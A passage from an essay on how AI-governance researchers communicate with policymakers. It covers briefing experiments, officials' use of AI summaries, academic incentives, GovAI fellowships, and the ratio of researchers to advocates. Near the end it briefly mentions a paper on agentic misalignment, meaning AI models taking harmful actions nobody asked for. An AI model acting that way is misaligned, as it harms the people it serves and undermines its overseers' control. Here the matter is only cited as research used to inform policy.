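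A third more municipalities using a policy would still be an impressive result for a 45-minute session. But Hjort and colleagues had deliberately picked an easy case. Reminder letters are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial, and a mayor can usually just start sending them. The mayors' own national confederation also backed the session. A researcher from an unfamiliar think tank who wants a legislature to regulate AI companies has none of these advantages.

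It is also impossible to tell how much the printed brief contributed, because the mayors who attended got it along with the talk and the questions. When the researchers later emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had not attended, relatively few clicked on it. That wasn't a proper test, but it is discouraging for anyone who plans only to email a PDF. Hjort and colleagues even allow that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well.

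Their other experiment is more useful for deciding what to put in a memo. They asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then offered to sell them the result of a real study. The officials paid with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, giving up about $36 worth on average. In the first round, they moved their estimates a little over a third of the way towards the study's result. About 28% didn't change their estimates at all, although rounding may explain some of those cases.

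The officials trusted larger studies more, but not by as much as the difference in size seemed to justify. An author therefore can't rely on readers to judge how good the evidence is from a sample size in brackets. It is safer to say in words that one study is much stronger than another. The experiment recorded officials' beliefs only minutes after they saw the result, so it can't show whether they would have remembered it when they had a decision to make.

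None of these experiments compares a short memo with a long paper, though health research has come closer. Jennifer Petkovic and colleagues (2016) reviewed randomised trials of short summaries of systematic reviews, which are long papers that pool all the studies on a question. The summaries were probably easier to understand than the full reviews, but it was unclear whether they led policymakers to use the evidence more. The experimental evidence for contacting officials is therefore stronger than the evidence for keeping memos short. The case for short memos rests mostly on common sense about busy readers, which may well be right, though California's legislators used a report of more than 50 pages.

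### Officials who read with AI

Officials who receive a 50-page report can now ask an AI model for a one-page summary. If most of them do, authors might not need to write one themselves.

Officials use AI a great deal. In a survey of 185 officials, GovAI found that most government workers were using it daily for routine tasks, but that distrust of its accuracy and security held back broader use. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a larger survey, by the consultancy Penta Group, of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 42% were most likely to use it for background research. The share who said AI informed their perspective on a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%.

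Civil servants' everyday uses of AI include summarising reports, according to the European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), which draws on 31 interviews. AI use varies by field, though. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that 93% of public-sector respondents in technology and digital services used AI, compared with 53% in social welfare and housing. The researchers recruited respondents through an online panel, whose members may be keener on technology than their colleagues.

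Neither GovAI's survey nor the others settle whether brevity still matters. To find out, somebody would have to present the same research to officials as a full report, an AI summary and the author's own memo, then compare what they understood and decided.

AI makes a long report more valuable, because an official can use it to ask about details that no memo would include. Michael's full cost model would be far more useful for this than the 150 words above. But a general AI summary of the report may omit the subsidy that the adviser has to comment on, and it could easily drop the caveat about grid connections. An official who doesn't trust AI's accuracy would have to check the summary against the report, which would take up much of the time the summary saved.

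AI summaries also help little if nobody opens the report. For now, it seems sensible to publish the full report with a summary by the author at the top. Officials who read only one page then see the caveats in the author's own words, and an AI model summarising the report can draw on them.

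## Academic publication and careers

Academics build careers mostly on papers that report something new, pass peer review, carry the author's name and are cited by other researchers. A policy memo does little for an academic career, because the official who asked for it may keep it private or circulate it without the author's name, and few people will cite it once the bill it discusses has passed.

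Writing for officials is also intentionally unoriginal. The geographer David Rose polled British members of parliament and found that most wanted a short overview of what is already known about an issue. Rosen, who reported the poll in a careers article for *Nature*, adds that policymakers rarely want to hear about a researcher's latest study. A researcher can therefore write what officials need without producing anything a journal would accept.

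Brundage (2024), who managed a policy research team at OpenAI when he wrote his career advice, warns that people who work in policy rarely get fair credit in the academic sense. Many documents list no authors, or carry the name of a policymaker who relied on unnamed staff. He advises people to keep a record of everything they contributed to, and says that employers know about the problem and look beyond a list of publications. Such a record helps with the next job at a think tank or an AI company, but a university committee may not know how to assess it.

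### What promotion committees count

The broadest evidence on universities comes from a study in *Nature* of 532 policies on promotion to full professor, from 121 countries. Research outputs were mentioned by 97% of the institutions studied, teaching by 93% and winning funding by 79%, according to Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions ‘rely too much on metrics’*. Citations matter less in these policies than many academics assume. Policies covering about three-quarters of researchers do not explicitly mention them, according to *GYA members and alumni publish Nature article exploring academic success*, from the researchers' own academy, the Global Young Academy.

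The study recorded whether a policy mentions a criterion, though, not how much weight a committee gives it. Policies mention teaching almost as often as research, but few academics at research universities would say that it counts almost as much.

Universities often treat policy advice as "service", the part of the job that is neither research nor teaching. Public health has closer ties to government than most fields, but *Assessing the Value of Public Health Practice in Faculty Tenure and Promotion* cites earlier work reporting that service alone is rarely enough for promotion or for tenure (a permanent academic post). In international relations, most scholars see some professional benefit in policy work but don't think their universities reward it in tenure decisions, and the heads of leading departments broadly agree.

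In a survey report by the academic publisher Sage, which Times Higher Education's *Policy impact undervalued by universities, say social scientists* covered in December 2025, social scientists also complained that universities undervalue policy impact. They didn't think their leaders cared enough about scholarship either. While 91% of researchers agreed that the ultimate goal of research is to build on the literature and enable future research, only 71% thought their institution's leaders agreed. They suspected that administrators cared most about journals' impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles. These findings are researchers' beliefs about their leaders, whose own views may differ.

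*Scan of Promising Efforts to Broaden Faculty Reward Systems* (Ozer, Renick and colleagues, 2023), written for a network of research funders, gives examples of attempts to change faculty rewards.

The United Kingdom goes further and pays universities for impact. Much of its public research funding is guided by a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework. In the 2021 round, impact outside academia made up 25% of a department's result and research outputs 60%. Departments submit case studies that describe a change, such as a new law, and trace it to their research. A memo can help show how the research reached a minister, but it doesn't qualify without underlying research that meets a quality threshold.

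The reward also goes to the institution. A department needed only about one case study for every 15 staff. Researchers who moved could list the impact on their CVs, but their new employer could not claim it, because the credit stayed with the university where the research took place. A junior academic on a short contract therefore still has good reason to write the paper first.

### Careers outside the university

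CSET has no tenure-track staff, so nobody there needs a journal article to keep their job, but they may need a public profile. Toner told ChinaTalk that attention is shifting from institutions to individual "brands". Some of her staff are eager to build one, while others, especially those who used to work in intelligence, hate the idea of posting on Twitter.

GovAI, which accepts both papers and memos, stays closer to academic life. Its 2025 advertisement for research fellows sets no strict educational requirements, and its alumni have gone on to universities such as Oxford and Cambridge. The posts are less secure than tenured ones because GovAI offers two-year contracts that it may renew. It typically pays between £80,000 and £100,000 a year in London.

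GovAI's three-month fellowships are hard to get. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and reached 18,000 in 2025. GovAI's next annual report puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 74 in the director's introduction and at 81, across three cohorts, in the chapter on training. Both figures are for the same programme, and GovAI doesn't explain the difference, but 81 matches the 125% increase it reports from 36 fellows in 2024. With either figure, there was less than one place for every 200 applications in 2025.

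About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety. GovAI picked its fellows from a very large pool, so many of them might have found such jobs without the fellowship. The figure also can't cover most of the 2025 fellows, because GovAI published it in early 2026, less than a year after they finished.

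Brundage's impression, which he calls anecdotal, is that the field has too few senior researchers and far more junior applicants than jobs. A junior researcher who writes only private memos for two years and then fails to get a permanent job will have little to show a university. A publication record also helps the people who leave GovAI for graduate school. Brundage recommends writing at several levels of formality, from social media posts to journal papers, partly because informal pieces bring feedback sooner.

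### What a paper adds

Peer review gives people outside a project a chance to find its mistakes before an official relies on it. The colleagues who check a memo often share its author's assumptions and deadline. Think tanks can arrange outside review themselves, as GovAI did when it asked experts and forecasters to examine Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk. But a think tank that organises its own review can choose the reviewers and publish over their objections, whereas a journal editor can refuse the paper. Journal reviewers also miss errors, and they seldom redo the analysis.

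Making a method public may be more useful than putting it through peer review. Epoch AI could adapt Michael's data centre estimate because GovAI had published the cost model, without involving a journal. If a memo relies on an analysis that nobody else can see, the official reading it has to take the author's word for it.

The main disadvantage of academic publication is delay. Brundage thinks many AI policy papers come out after they would have been most useful, and that even a month can matter. A paper on the safety of a particular AI model may come out after the company has replaced the model. AI researchers reduce this problem by posting papers online before peer review. Officials can then read the work early, but without the assurance that review provides.

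Policymaking can also be much slower than journal publication. Rosen describes a Swedish research group that was developing a test of whether chemicals build up in fish. The test would be faster and need about a third as many animals, but the group's leader expected to wait ten years for the OECD to adopt it. A year of peer review would matter little over that period, and regulators would want the test checked anyway. In Australia, by contrast, a new environmental policy moved quickly once a new minister took office, and officials could draw on research that was already well established.

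It makes sense to write the memo first if the decision is a few weeks away, and to put more work into the paper if officials may use the method for years.

### One study, two documents

Researchers can publish an academic paper and a policy brief on the same work. In May 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues posted *Measurement to Meaning*, a paper about what AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) can prove. In September, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a seven-page brief based on it, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025).

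The brief reduces the paper's framework to three questions: what a company claims about its model, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The researchers apply these to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly about 65% of the time. In their view, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To show that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, a company would need tests in other fields, such as medicine, and questions with open-ended answers. The score gives hardly any support for a claim about general reasoning.

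The paper uses several types of validity, a term from educational and psychological testing for how well the evidence supports an interpretation of a score. The brief rephrases these as questions an official could ask a company, such as whether the test covers all the relevant cases. Its first page has four key takeaways for readers who stop there. The researchers also recommend requiring developers of AI for critical uses, such as healthcare, to state before release which claims their tests support and why.

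The brief is closer to an explainer with a recommendation attached than to the kind of document Wasil recommends, because it addresses policymakers in general and no particular official has to act on it. That may keep it useful for longer, since its questions would still apply after companies stop using GPQA. Salaudeen and colleagues refer readers to the version of the paper they posted online, so an official could inspect the method but could not assume that a journal had reviewed it.

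Writing a second document takes time that researchers could spend on their next paper. The brief's four authors were a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral candidate and two assistant professors, and people in such posts usually don't have tenure.

HAI at least gave them a publisher with an audience in government. A doctoral student at a university with no such institute may have to do everything alone. In a post for UPEN, a network of British universities that work with policymakers, Cairney and Oliver object that universities and governments generally decide whether academics should engage with policy, while individual researchers bear the burden. Cairney and Oliver add that women and people of colour face greater risks when they engage.

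Think tanks can share the extra work more easily, because funders pay for briefings as well as research and the organisation can hire editors. In a university, a tenured co-author risks the least by spending time on the brief, although a junior colleague may want the contacts that come from writing it. It seems fair to agree on who will write it before the project starts.

### Too many researchers?

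Some people in the field think the choice between papers and memos matters much less than the shortage of people who talk to politicians. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued this in a series of posts in 2025. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers in American AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to one. He estimates that the ratio is still nearly three to one if researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals.

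Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. A surveyor is worth having if there are a thousand builders, but if there are only two, the surveyor would be more useful with a hammer. Green-Lowe thinks most AI governance research is too abstract even to help advocates, because it rarely comments on a particular law.

He based the count on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He classed people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, people who work on technical safety and anyone who seemed to oppose all coordinated governance of AI.

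Green-Lowe admits that he made snap judgements about who belonged to the field, and he didn't publish the list, so readers can't check it. Some of his choices substantially affect the ratio of researchers to advocates. He excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to about four. He also excluded the ten people at his own organisation, and counting them as advocates would lower it to about 3.1. He also had a stake in the result, because most of the big donors in AI safety had refused to fund his group.

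Job titles are a poor guide to who talks to officials. According to GovAI's call for its 2027 fellowships, reproduced in Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships* (2026), "at GovAI, researchers do their own policy engagement". CSET's analysts brief officials too. Research can also reach officials without going through advocates, contrary to what the surveyor comparison assumes. California's working group, for example, wrote its report directly for the governor.

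A 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, also gives the figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate, based on Green-Lowe's numbers. The author runs the French think tank CeSIA, which does advocacy of this kind, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He would like as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many.

His complaint about incentives is harder to dismiss than the ratio. He writes that there is "no h-index for minds changed", referring to a score based on an academic's papers and citations. Funders treat a second group with the same message as redundant, although officials may need to hear it several times from independent people. He also cites a count of the meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of the 97 meetings, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Researchers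 who switch from long papers to short memos do nothing to correct that imbalance if they never meet officials.

He admits that organisations that only do advocacy can reach a "glass ceiling" in international institutions, and that his own group gets some of its invitations because it looks serious. He also relies on research himself, using a paper on agentic misalignment (AI models taking harmful actions that nobody asked for) in all his presentations to policymakers.

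GovAI partly agrees about the shortage. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists communications staff and policy engagement professionals among the people the field most needs, and offers places to those who don't want research to be their main job.

Toner had already described a middle course in an interview with Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk. Schneider asked whether good research is enough to shape policy or whether that takes "dark arts". Toner said there is "a lot of space in between" posting a white paper on a website and going "full political dark arts". CSET's briefings fall in that space, and she was considering whether CSET should make videos as well. Schneider still doubted that people who enjoy careful, factual work could share an organisation with political fighters, because he thought their cultures and incentives were too different.
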